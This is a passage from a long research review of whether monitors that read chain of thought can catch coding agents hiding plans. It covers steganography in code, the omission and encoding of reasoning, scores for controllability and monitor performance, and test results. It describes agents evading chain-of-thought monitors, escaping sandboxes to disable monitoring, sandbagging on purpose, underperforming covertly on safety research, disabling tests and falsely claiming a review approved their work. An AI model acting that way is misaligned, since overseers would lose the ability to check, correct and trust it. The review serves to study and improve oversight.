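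An agent with a command line is an exception, because it could download an open model and run an encoding program on it, with full access to that model's probabilities. Dimgba and Williams cite work by Rippin and colleagues in which agents with tools built sophisticated steganographic systems. But the agent would have to write or fetch the encoder through tool calls, which an action-only monitor can read.

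### Which messages would fit

Code can easily carry a short signal. One bit is enough to record that the refund code still contains the mistake, that the agent suspects a test, or that another agent should wait. Four bits are enough to pick a plan from a list of 16. Short signals are also the hardest to detect, since the agent has to make only a few coding choices to send them and can stick to the most natural ones. They could do real harm if both sides already know what the signals mean.

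The 33 bits in the invented function could also hold a four-character password. A 128-bit cryptographic key would need about 150 lines at the best rate that Choi and colleagues measured, and considerably more if the code had to look normal. A large project of ten thousand lines, at 0.8 bits per line, could in principle carry 1,000 characters, enough for a detailed plan. But the agent would be repeatedly using nearly every choice it had to hide data, and Cachin's result on repetition implies that even small departures from its habits would then become noticeable.

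The style of an agent's code has too little room to hide long reasoning. In Pai and Xian's MD5 test, each of the 196 steps had to pass on four 32-bit numbers, or 128 bits. To hide them in its code style, an agent would have to write about 150 lines for each step and nearly 30,000 lines for one digest, all of them plausible parts of the program it was asked to write. In a plain comment, the same four numbers fit on one line. An agent that needs to reason at length has far more room in readable comments and notes, where a monitor that reads the full transcript can find the reasoning.

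## How models learn to leave out or encode their reasoning

A model has easier ways to hide a plan from a monitor than encoding it in the style of its code. The billing agent could never write about the refunds, refer to them with private words such as "grey", or put a reminder in the order of its import lines.

Leaving reasoning out is easiest for a model, replacing it with new words is harder, and hiding it in ordinary text is hardest. Omission works whenever the model can do the task without writing the reasoning out. Substitution works only if the model uses its new words consistently and still understands them later. Hiding a message in ordinary text has the same requirements, and the visible text must also make sense. Models have done all three in experiments, but they succeeded less with the harder ones.

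### Leaving thoughts out

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bowen Baker and other researchers at the company penalised a coding agent for thoughts about cheating. The agent had to make all the unit tests pass in partly finished repositories. It sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests, and it often said so in its chain of thought. In the experiment, a monitor read the chain of thought during training, and the agent got a lower reward whenever the monitor flagged an intention to cheat.

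The agent trained with the penalty cheated less than one trained without it, and it completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating.

In one pair of examples, the unpenalised agent wrote that it would make all the tests skip themselves, and then did so. The penalised agent wrote about possible causes of the bug and which function to repair, and mentioned adapting the test only in passing. It then replaced the failing check with a code comment, where it gave the excuse that the value might vary and that it was adjusting the expectation. OpenAI points out that this kind of cheating could succeed only because the monitor in the experiment read the chain of thought and not the agent's actions.

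Nothing in the penalised agent's thoughts suggests that it encoded its reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* likewise notes that the incriminating reasoning disappeared in this experiment, but that nobody showed that the remaining text carried hidden information the model needed. The simplest explanation is that deleting a failing check takes so little thought that the agent doesn't need to write it out.

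Models can also learn to leave out thoughts that nobody penalises. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on three tasks, each with a flaw that a model could exploit. In the coding task, a program had to pass two visible tests, and a third, hidden test checked whether it really solved the problem. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third task, the models translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the checker accepted any statement that compiled, even a meaningless one.

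In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though the reward depended only on the checker. The models wrote what looked like honest attempts, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave answers that exploited the flaw. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse in all three tasks. In the coding task, that reward reduced cheating for about 400 training steps, but the cheating returned once the model learned to cheat without revealing it in the chain of thought.

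The researchers had encouraged cheating, with examples in the coding task and hints in the mathematics task, so these runs are poor evidence of how often it arises naturally but better evidence of how models conceal it. A separate model graded the final chains of thought from 0 to 4 on how easy they were to follow (legibility) and how fully they explained the answer (coverage). After training with the monitor's reward, the coding model scored 4.0 for legibility and 1.7 for coverage, meaning its reasoning was easy to follow but left out much of what led to the program.

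### Control over the chain of thought

In these experiments, models took many training steps to learn to omit thoughts. A model that can shape its thoughts on request could omit them immediately, so OpenAI measures chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The score is the percentage of chains of thought that comply. Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often wrote mid-reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly.

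Reassuringly, models in that study had less control when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning cut one small open model's controllability score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was then unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a very different result. The table combines the card's figures with two earlier ones from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

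| Model | Length of chain of thought | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The length matters because a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to break the instruction. Ten thousand characters of English are roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so the first two scores are not comparable with the other three, which are comparable with each other and rise steeply. Those three come from question-answering tasks, but OpenAI found that scores on these tasks closely track scores on the full test, which includes programming. AISI saw the same jump in its own test, where Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Astra's control weakened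 considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

OpenAI does not know the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training and that architectural changes were not responsible. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the earlier trend, and the increase correlated with the growth in capability without a chain of thought.

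That correlation makes sense, because a model that does not need its written reasoning can fill it with anything. In one test, models were told to think about something else while identifying the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the question anyway, while Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. In another case, Astra was told to alternate capital and lowercase letters, and it wrote out its calculation in that style, which was ugly but readable. A high score therefore shows that a model can leave reasoning out or change how it looks, not that it can conceal reasoning it needs.

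Astra sometimes wrote less reasoning without being asked. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor would read only its chain of thought. Astra then wrote far fewer thoughts, and some successful attacks at the highest effort levels contained only tool calls. Mentioning the monitor did not lead to concealment in another test, where Astra had to answer questions wrongly on purpose, so the tendency depends on the task.

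### Replacing forbidden words

Leaving out a reasoning step doesn't work when the model needs that step to solve the problem. If training penalises the words the model uses for the step, the model can express it in other words. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* tested this by banning strings that small models normally needed to solve a problem.

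In one task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips, told only whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before. Training penalised writing "Heads" and "Tails". The model learned to write two unrelated letters instead and still solved 98% of the problems. To check whether it relied on these letters, the researchers began its reasoning with text that included one fixed letter, regardless of the coin's actual state. Accuracy dropped to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they used the same text without the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model was evidently using the letters to keep track of the coin.

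Another task used stories in which characters hold different beliefs, and training penalised the model for using the characters' names. At first the model used fewer names and did worse, but it recovered by using replacements such as nicknames. It also replaced names in stories it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general habit and not just a list of substitutes.

The experiment with multiplication problems shows how hard it is to stop a model from expressing an idea by banning words. When the researchers penalised the multiplication sign, the model wrote a word for it. When they penalised the obvious words, it used another symbol. When they finally banned about 70 strings, it used a rare character that looks almost the same as the original sign.

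All of this got past a program that only searches for strings. A person or a language model reading a whole coin-flip solution would probably work out what the two letters meant in seconds. The models were also small, with three to seven billion parameters, and only one of the three training runs in the final coin experiment learned a working code within six hours. In the coin and multiplication tasks, the substitutions appeared where the researchers had penalized very short answers, which stopped the model from taking the easier route of dropping its reasoning.

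A filter that searches code comments for suspicious words would therefore be a weak defence, especially if a developer also trained the model against it. The researchers also suggest that penalising something harmless, such as swearing, could teach a model to disguise more serious matters, but their experiments do not test this.

### Why wording should drift first

A model's wording can also change without any ban. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, uses the term "linguistic drift" for a model developing its own ways of expressing things until outsiders can't follow. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't explicitly reward readable thoughts, so it doesn't correct wording that outsiders find obscure. Developers also have a reason to penalise long reasoning, because it costs money, and such a penalty favours shorthand.

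Schulz expects drift to appear before steganography, even in a model that encodes its reasoning on purpose. Drift only has to make sense to the model, while steganography also has to produce a plausible cover. But models could skip drift, the visible stage, if they find a reason to hide their thoughts only after they have become good at disguise.

Training choices could also change the order. Many developers penalise a model for straying too far from how it wrote before reinforcement learning, which keeps the vocabulary familiar but does not stop familiar words from taking on new meanings. Training against a monitor that penalises certain topics encourages new words for them. A stricter monitor that penalises anything odd encourages text that looks innocent, so it could push a model from drift towards steganography.

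Released models show signs of drift. Schulz cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 used ordinary terms in strange ways. In the Astra system card, AISI reports that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning. AISI could still generally understand Astra's writing, and expects that some of the odd phrases would be clear to someone who knew the context. AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra becomes harder to read in the later turns of long tasks, which is where a coding agent does most of its work.

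Models may also use euphemisms, which is a milder change. In a test with impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary modularisation (dividing a program into parts). OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate, but a monitor could still miss it because the misleading description uses ordinary words.

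### Reasoning outside the tags

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a model could omit, displace or encode its reasoning. The model solved simple equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044 and had to put its reasoning between thinking tags. A monitor read the chain of thought and predicted whether the answer would be right. The reward was highest when the answer was right but the monitor had predicted it would be wrong. The goal is artificial, but it rewards reasoning that helps the model solve the equation without helping the monitor predict the result.

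During training, some models learned to put reasoning outside the thinking tags, so the monitor saw incomplete working and rejected it. This also lost them the reward for correct formatting. The behaviour closely resembles planning in a code comment while a monitor reads only the chain of thought. The researchers excluded these runs from their results and do not report how many there were, so the finding shows that the behaviour can arise but not how readily.

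In the remaining runs, a model with three billion parameters mostly omitted steps. Its responses shrank from about 150 tokens to 100, and the monitor rejected nearly all of its reasoning. Its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60% because it sometimes made mistakes in the steps it no longer wrote down. A model with seven billion parameters could fool the monitor without this loss, so more capable models evidently lose less accuracy when they omit steps.

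The researchers then discouraged omission by adding a reward for reasoning that made the answer easier for the model itself to predict. Encoding was now the best strategy in theory, since the model could decode the text and the monitor could not. The smaller model rarely learned to do this. In one of five runs, it stopped evading the monitor and wrote out all its working. In three, it left out some steps and also wrote mistakes that it ignored when giving its answer. In the last run, the monitor had instructions to accept incomplete working, so omission no longer helped. The model wrote heavily encoded text and became much worse at solving the equations.

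### Hiding a message in ordinary text

The equation experiment is typical of research on encoding. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests from 2025 and reports that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text became more complex. Schulz describes work in which Emmons and colleagues gave models increasing help with evading a monitor. The models had some success with specific plans and more with strategies found by an automated search, but they evaded the monitor completely only after reinforcement learning against it.

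*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) examines where such attempts fail. The researchers asked three smaller commercial models to hide short messages in replies to everyday requests, such as for travel advice. They gave each model a rule for encoding the message and collected 400 replies per model under each of six rules, 7,200 in total. Each model then received its own replies, with the rule, and tried to recover the messages. A conventional program that knew the correct message also checked each reply for it. This separates errors in encoding the message from errors in recovering it, which most earlier tests had counted together.

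The models often failed to write the message correctly. They got every letter right in 1,422 of 2,400 replies (59%) under the two rules that specified exactly where the letters had to go. On the harder of these rules, Gemini-3.5-Flash succeeded in 338 of 400 replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 262, and GPT-5.4-mini in only 17. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's replies were too short to hold the message.

The models also put messages in patterns that the rule had not specified. The checking program found 706 such replies, 675 of them from Gemini. The researchers had identified some of these patterns only after looking at the replies, so they ran the same checks on 1,500 replies with unrelated messages. They found no matches, which makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. An overseer who knows a model's instructions may therefore still not know where its message is.

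These results concern prose and very short messages that the model already had. In the terms of Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, they test messaging, not reasoning in hidden text.

### Comparing readers who can and cannot decode

Hidden reasoning in code or prose is also hard to define. Cachin's test for hidden messages compares a suspicious text with the distribution of innocent ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that this is circular for a model's reasoning, because collecting innocent examples requires knowing which ones are innocent. Using another model's reasoning as the reference may not help, because normal reasoning differs between models.

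They propose to measure what a message does for its readers. One reader, the receiver, may know the code. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both attempt a task with the message and without it, and the steganographic gap is the difference between their gains:

gap = (receiver's score with message − receiver's score without) − (sentinel's score with message − sentinel's score without)

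In the formal definition, each score is the best average result that any reader of that type could achieve. Experimenters can only estimate this from actual models.

Suppose the billing agent fixes 40% of related bugs without an earlier note and 80% with it, while a comparable model improves from 40% to 50%. The agent gains 40 percentage points and the other model gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the agent's gain gives 0.75, so three quarters of the benefit is available only to the agent. If the comparable model also reached 80%, the gap would be zero. The note would still help the agent, but it would contain nothing private. The comments that Pan, Sun and colleagues borrowed from stronger models are closer to this case, because they helped models that had not written them.

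Unlike Cachin's definition, this one can detect a message that is statistically indistinguishable from normal text. It also applies equally well to code and prose. However, the result depends on the sentinel and task. A sentinel that cannot read French would make a plain French note look steganographic, and a hidden reminder about refunds would create no gap on a task unrelated to refunds.

An agent's honest shorthand could also produce a positive gap if outsiders cannot read it, so a gap does not prove that the agent intends to hide anything. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues use "steganographic reasoning" and "encoded reasoning" as synonyms, and their measure fits the broader idea of encoded reasoning better than the idea of a disguised message. The measure cannot detect omitted reasoning, because omission leaves no text to compare.

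### Agreeing on a code

Two agents that want to exchange hidden messages have to use the same scheme, including every detail that affects decoding. If they can't discuss it openly, they have to arrive at it independently. With an even chance of choosing the same general method and an even chance of agreeing on each of four settings, they would match completely about 3% of the time. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that independent tool-using agents often settled on the same broad families of scheme but seldom agreed on every detail.

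A model writing to itself seems to avoid this problem. When it later reads the text, it has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as when it wrote it, and so the same habits. Within a session, it also has the same context. Reinforcement learning can simultaneously teach it to write and read a code, as happened with the coin flips. A hidden channel from a model to its later self should therefore be easier to establish than one between two different models. The advantage shrinks between sessions, when the context is gone, and may shrink further if the developer has updated the model.

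In Tailor and colleagues' experiment, each model first tried to read its own replies. In 168 of the 7,200 replies, the checking program could recover the message but the model that wrote the reply could not. For the two rules with fixed positions, the models failed to read 59 of the 1,422 messages they had placed correctly, or about 4%. Sharing the writer's weights therefore does not guarantee that a reader can decode messages reliably, even when the reader also has the rule.

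A 4% error rate in reading would be tolerable for a single message but not for a long calculation. If errors were independent and each step relied on the one before, fewer than half of 20-step chains would finish without a reading error, and writing errors were far more common.

Gemini often missed small changes to the hidden message. When the researchers changed one character of the message in 58 replies, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the new one in four. When they replaced the whole message, it read 48 of 49 correctly. It seems to have used the hidden letters as clues to guess a likely word. That works for words, but an intermediate result in a calculation may have no likely value to guess.

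The evidence that models are especially good at decoding their own codes is mixed. In 158 replies with one of the improvised patterns, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini could have done well because it shares the habits of the model that wrote most of the replies, but it may simply be a better decoder. Some of its advantage also disappeared when the researchers explained to the other models where to look. On 72 of Gemini's replies with improvised patterns, this explanation raised the number of messages Claude recovered from 5 to 57, and the number GPT-5.4-mini recovered from 16 to 30.

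If a model does read its own codes best, an overseer can use a copy of it as a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues divide a monitor's error into two parts: failing to predict what the model will do after a given chain of thought, and failing to recognise that behaviour as bad. Using a copy of the model removes the first part by construction. They cite an experiment by Stickland and Korbak in which the best monitor for a model trained to obfuscate its reasoning was the model itself. But the 168 missed messages suggest that even a copy would overlook some hidden content.

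### Hiding an answer in a code patch

Most of the experiments on encoding use prose, arithmetic or puzzles. The Astra system card describes a test closer to a coding agent's work. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol software tasks and a secret mathematics problem, and told them to hide the numerical answer in their code changes without alerting a monitor. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, so that the model would need written reasoning.

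Neither model solved the problems unnoticed. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved its problems, but a monitor that read the full transcript always noticed the mathematics. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot perform steganographic reasoning, and that its ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need no chain of thought.

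The forum post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls the claim that Astra cannot do steganography unjustified. This criticism has some merit. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, and it would not have that advantage if a model were hiding an unknown plan. A model could also underperform on purpose in such a test, and Astra can do so when told to. The result is good evidence that Astra did not hide long reasoning under these conditions, but it does not show that Astra never could.

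Hiding a message is easier when it requires no calculation. In another of OpenAI's tests, both models hid the same confidential quarterly figures in a write-up of a conference. Astra usually put them in HTML comments as conspicuous encoded strings. Sol used subtler places, such as captions and image data, and the monitor caught it less often. Released models can therefore hide small amounts of data in the files they write, at least in a test that gives them a reason to.

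The mathematics test mainly measures whether a model can hide the calculation behind an answer. The answer is a number that takes up little space in a patch, and the monitor could succeed by noticing the calculation alone. A reminder that the refund code is still wrong would require no such calculation, so the test does not show whether a model could hide such a reminder in ordinary code.

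## What monitors miss when they read only the chain of thought

The monitor in OpenAI's mathematics test read the full transcript and had specific instructions on what to look for. Other monitors have less of the transcript or vaguer instructions, and both differences affect how much they miss.

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor can err by missing a session in which the agent misbehaved or by flagging one in which it did nothing wrong. Its true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of bad sessions that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest sessions that it flags. Its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest sessions that it does not flag, or 1 − FPR.

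OpenAI combines these rates in one score, which Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, call g-mean²:

score = TPR × TNR

Suppose a company checks 1,000 sessions of its billing agent, and the agent concealed an error in 100 of them. A monitor flags 80 of those 100 sessions and 45 of the 900 honest ones. Its TPR is 0.80, its FPR is 0.05 and its TNR is 0.95, so its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that ignores the record and flags a random fraction *q* of sessions scores *q*(1 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the monitor flags half of them. A monitor that flags nothing classifies 90% of these sessions correctly but scores zero, because its TPR is zero.

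The score does not depend on how common misbehaviour is. Guan and colleagues wanted this property because models misbehave at different rates, and a measure such as accuracy would change with those rates even if the monitor worked equally well on every model. But the rate matters to a company that has to act on the alerts. Suppose the billing agent concealed an error in only one session in 1,000. Over 10,000 sessions, the same monitor would catch 8 of the 10 bad ones and flag about 500 honest ones. Its score would still be 0.76, but fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

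Serious misbehaviour may well be rare in ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of each in a simulation. The company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them. Over that many tasks, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would raise more than 500 false alarms.

The score is also unreliable when a model rarely misbehaves. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), the same researchers describe a training run in which the score on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to collapse. The model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, and the calculation counted its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. The researchers now use some of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to compute the score. After about 600 training steps, too few problems qualified under this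 method to report a score.

### The case for reading the reasoning in 2025

Guan and colleagues' comparison of monitors, published in December 2025, covered 24 test environments of three types. In the first type, the researchers changed something in the agent's instructions and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. For example, they told a model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and in some of its chains of thought, it then decided to answer wrongly. The second type used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a calculation that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor had to identify which solution the agent had used. The third type had outcomes that the researchers could check, such as an impossible coding task where an agent can make all the tests pass only by cheating.

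GPT-5 Thinking was the monitor. It did only moderately well when it read the agent's actions and final answers, and did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort when it read the chain of thought alone. It generally did best with both. Longer chains of thought made agents easier to monitor. OpenAI also reported that a monitor gained more from thinking for longer when it could read the agent's reasoning.

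The impossible coding tasks suggest why the reasoning helped monitors so much. If an agent tampers with a test and reports a successful repair, its actions and report might look like those of an honest but careless programmer. In one published example, however, the agent wrote in its chain of thought that its trick was "arguably cheating", which showed that it knew what it was doing.

A model's chain of thought can leave out what influenced its answer. Monitors did very poorly in an environment designed to reveal whether a model was changing its moral judgements to please the user. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025. Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned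 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

Those percentages may overstate how much a monitor would miss. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava found a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't explicitly mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures. A monitor that examines the steps could therefore notice an influence that a search for mentions of the hint would miss.

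### Astra's shorter and missing thoughts

In September 2026, OpenAI ran an updated version of the same suite on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than the action-only monitor. But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, both through the full transcript and, for most chain-of-thought lengths, through the chain of thought.

Most of the difference came from short chains of thought that left out the evidence the monitor needed, and Astra's chain of thought was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of the same length, much of the gap disappeared, but it remained in two environments. In one, a set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale. A monitor that read only this reasoning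 had little chance of noticing the patient's influence.

Astra was easier than Sol to monitor through its actions alone. This is partly a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But Astra also scored higher on one test because it hid confidential figures more clumsily than Sol, and Sol scored lower on the impossible coding tasks because some of its honest work looked suspicious and set off false alarms. A higher score can therefore mean that an agent is more open, that it is worse at hiding things, or just that its honest work looks less suspicious.

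Astra's attacks on a decoy server are the clearest evidence against relying on the chain of thought alone. Astra seldom attacked the server unprompted, so OpenAI instructed it to, then counted how many of the successful attacks were caught by a monitor that read only the chain of thought. The monitor caught all of them when the instructions did not mention monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when the instructions mentioned such a monitor, even though they did not ask Astra to hide anything, and fewer still when they told Astra to evade it.

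Some of these attacks contained only tool calls, so a CoT-only monitor received the agent's inputs but nothing the agent wrote. A more capable monitor limited to the CoT would do no better, because the evidence isn't there. The full-transcript monitor caught every successful attack, and OpenAI notes that the actions were highly incriminating.

A developer could treat an empty chain of thought as a warning sign. That would catch the attacks on the decoy server that had no chain of thought, but Astra also leaves its chain of thought empty in ordinary tests, so the rule would flag a lot of honest work.

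Two further tests looked more like a coding agent's normal job. In one, OpenAI restored partly finished Codex sessions from its own employees and gave the agent a secret second task, such as disabling a monitor or copying protected model weights. The monitor saw the session without the secret instruction. Astra evaded the monitor that read only the chain of thought much more often than Sol did, especially when Astra had step-by-step guidance and used little reasoning. Evasion was close to zero against a monitor that read the full transcript and was tuned to miss as little as possible.

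In the other test, the agent worked on an ordinary coding task inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and processes the model's tools can reach. Its secret task was to escape the sandbox and switch off a monitoring process. OpenAI used 40 coding tasks and 10 deliberately flawed sandboxes. Astra could again evade the CoT-only monitor, particularly at low reasoning effort. At higher effort, it wrote more and was more likely to mention the secret task by accident. It never evaded the full-transcript monitor while completing the task.

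These results come from an agent that was told to misbehave and, in most cases, to hide it, so they measure ability rather than inclination. That ability seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage and escape.

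### When reasoning misleads the monitor

A result from late 2026 complicates the apparent case for giving a monitor everything. AISI ran a security simulation, with no real systems involved, in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra, the agent. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

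The monitor caught 81 of every 100 violations without the reasoning and 49 with it. A fair comparison would also count false alarms, and reading the reasoning might have prevented many of these on honest records. But for the two monitors to score equally on OpenAI's own measure, the action-only monitor would have had to flag about 40% or more of honest records, which would make it nearly useless in practice. The monitor that read the full transcript therefore probably did worse on that measure too.

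Exame reports that OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records in the comparison or explain why the monitor got worse. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 32 percentage points if each condition had 100 violations, but a plausible one if each had 15. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell whether the result would recur with another monitor, agent or kind of violation.

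AISI raises the possibility of correlated failures, where models from the same family may have similar blind spots. This can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor came from the agent's family in both conditions, and shared blind spots should also have impaired it when it read the actions. The explanation works better as the narrower claim that a monitor is especially likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own.

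The chain of thought may also have supplied an innocent reading of the actions, as it did in one of the sabotage runs in OpenAI's restored Codex sessions. Astra sent requests for a model to an unmonitored server while continuing with genuine benchmark work, and presented the change as a narrow test that it was permitted to run. A specialised monitor with the full transcript did not rate this as suspicious enough to flag. An action-only monitor could still have read any excuses in the visible messages, but not the reasoning that supported them.

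Or the longer record may have distracted the monitor. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same records to a monitor from another company, and by replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. AISI could not run the first check at the time because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full chain of thought only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

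Until somebody finds the cause, a developer could run two monitors, one given only the actions and one given the full transcript, and investigate whenever either raises an alert. In AISI's simulation, this pair would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because the action-only monitor caught 81%. However, the false alarms of both monitors would add up, except where they flag the same honest session.

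### What the actions leave out

An action-only monitor also has serious gaps. According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough for such a monitor to flag, but subtler misbehaviour can be hard to tell from an honest mistake.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is especially hard to detect from actions because an agent that fails on purpose can act exactly like one that can't do the task. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a sandbagging monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on a programming test with the same instruction.

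OpenAI then gave full transcripts, with the instruction to underperform removed, to the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice. On the multiple-choice test, this layer caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model, whether or not the model was trying to hide it. On the programming test, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging when Astra was not told to evade detection, and 2.1% when Astra was told to. That test had 50 tasks with three runs each, so 2.1% is at most three runs.

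A specialised monitor that read only Sol's reasoning caught nearly all of its deliberate mistakes on the multiple-choice test, while a general monitor with access to the same reasoning and everything else caught almost none. This suggests that what a monitor looks for can matter more than how much it reads. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports a similar case from real work. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on some safety and alignment tasks. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

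To test this more carefully, the researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks and described them either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that Astra finds such tasks dubious and is reluctant to refuse openly. Its chain of thought sometimes contains a brief ethical doubt before the poor work begins. The motive makes little difference to a monitor. The researchers established the pattern by comparing many runs under two descriptions, and a monitor that reads one session at a time cannot make that comparison.

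### Plain statements in ordinary sessions

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from tests, and models often suspect that they are being tested. Exame reports a November 2026 OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions that OpenAI examined. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may misbehave because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

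In August 2026, the research lab Transluce avoided this problem by studying past coding sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from the lab's own use of coding agents. Transluce built detailed judges for two kinds of misbehaviour. One was overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task complete or concealing an error. The other was monitor evasion, which the lab defined as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. This includes switching off a test as well as hiding from an automated monitor.

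Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Some agents merged changes into a project's main branch without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

In those last cases, unlike in Astra's silent attacks, the agent wrote in plain language that an action was wrong and then took it. A CoT-only monitor could have flagged the session before the agent touched the tests. An action-only monitor would have seen a disabled test, but not whether the agent knew that disabling it was wrong. As in 2025, the reasoning was useful because it showed what the agent knew.

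The study does not show how often real agents conceal their reasons. The judges could only find misbehaviour that left a trace in the transcript, so an agent that underperformed as discreetly as Astra would probably not appear in either percentage. Apart from any false alarms by the judges, the percentages are best read as minimums for these sessions. They also show that a simple monitor can catch a good deal of misbehaviour in ordinary coding work by reading the transcript.

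A rate of 1.9% also makes false alarms less of a problem. If the monitor from the billing example, with its TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.05, checked 10,000 sessions, it would catch 152 of the 190 severe cases and flag about 490 honest sessions, so roughly one alert in four would be real. A team could check that many alerts by hand, but the monitor would be very hard to use if only one session in 1,000 were bad.

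### Displaced, encoded and unwritten plans in code

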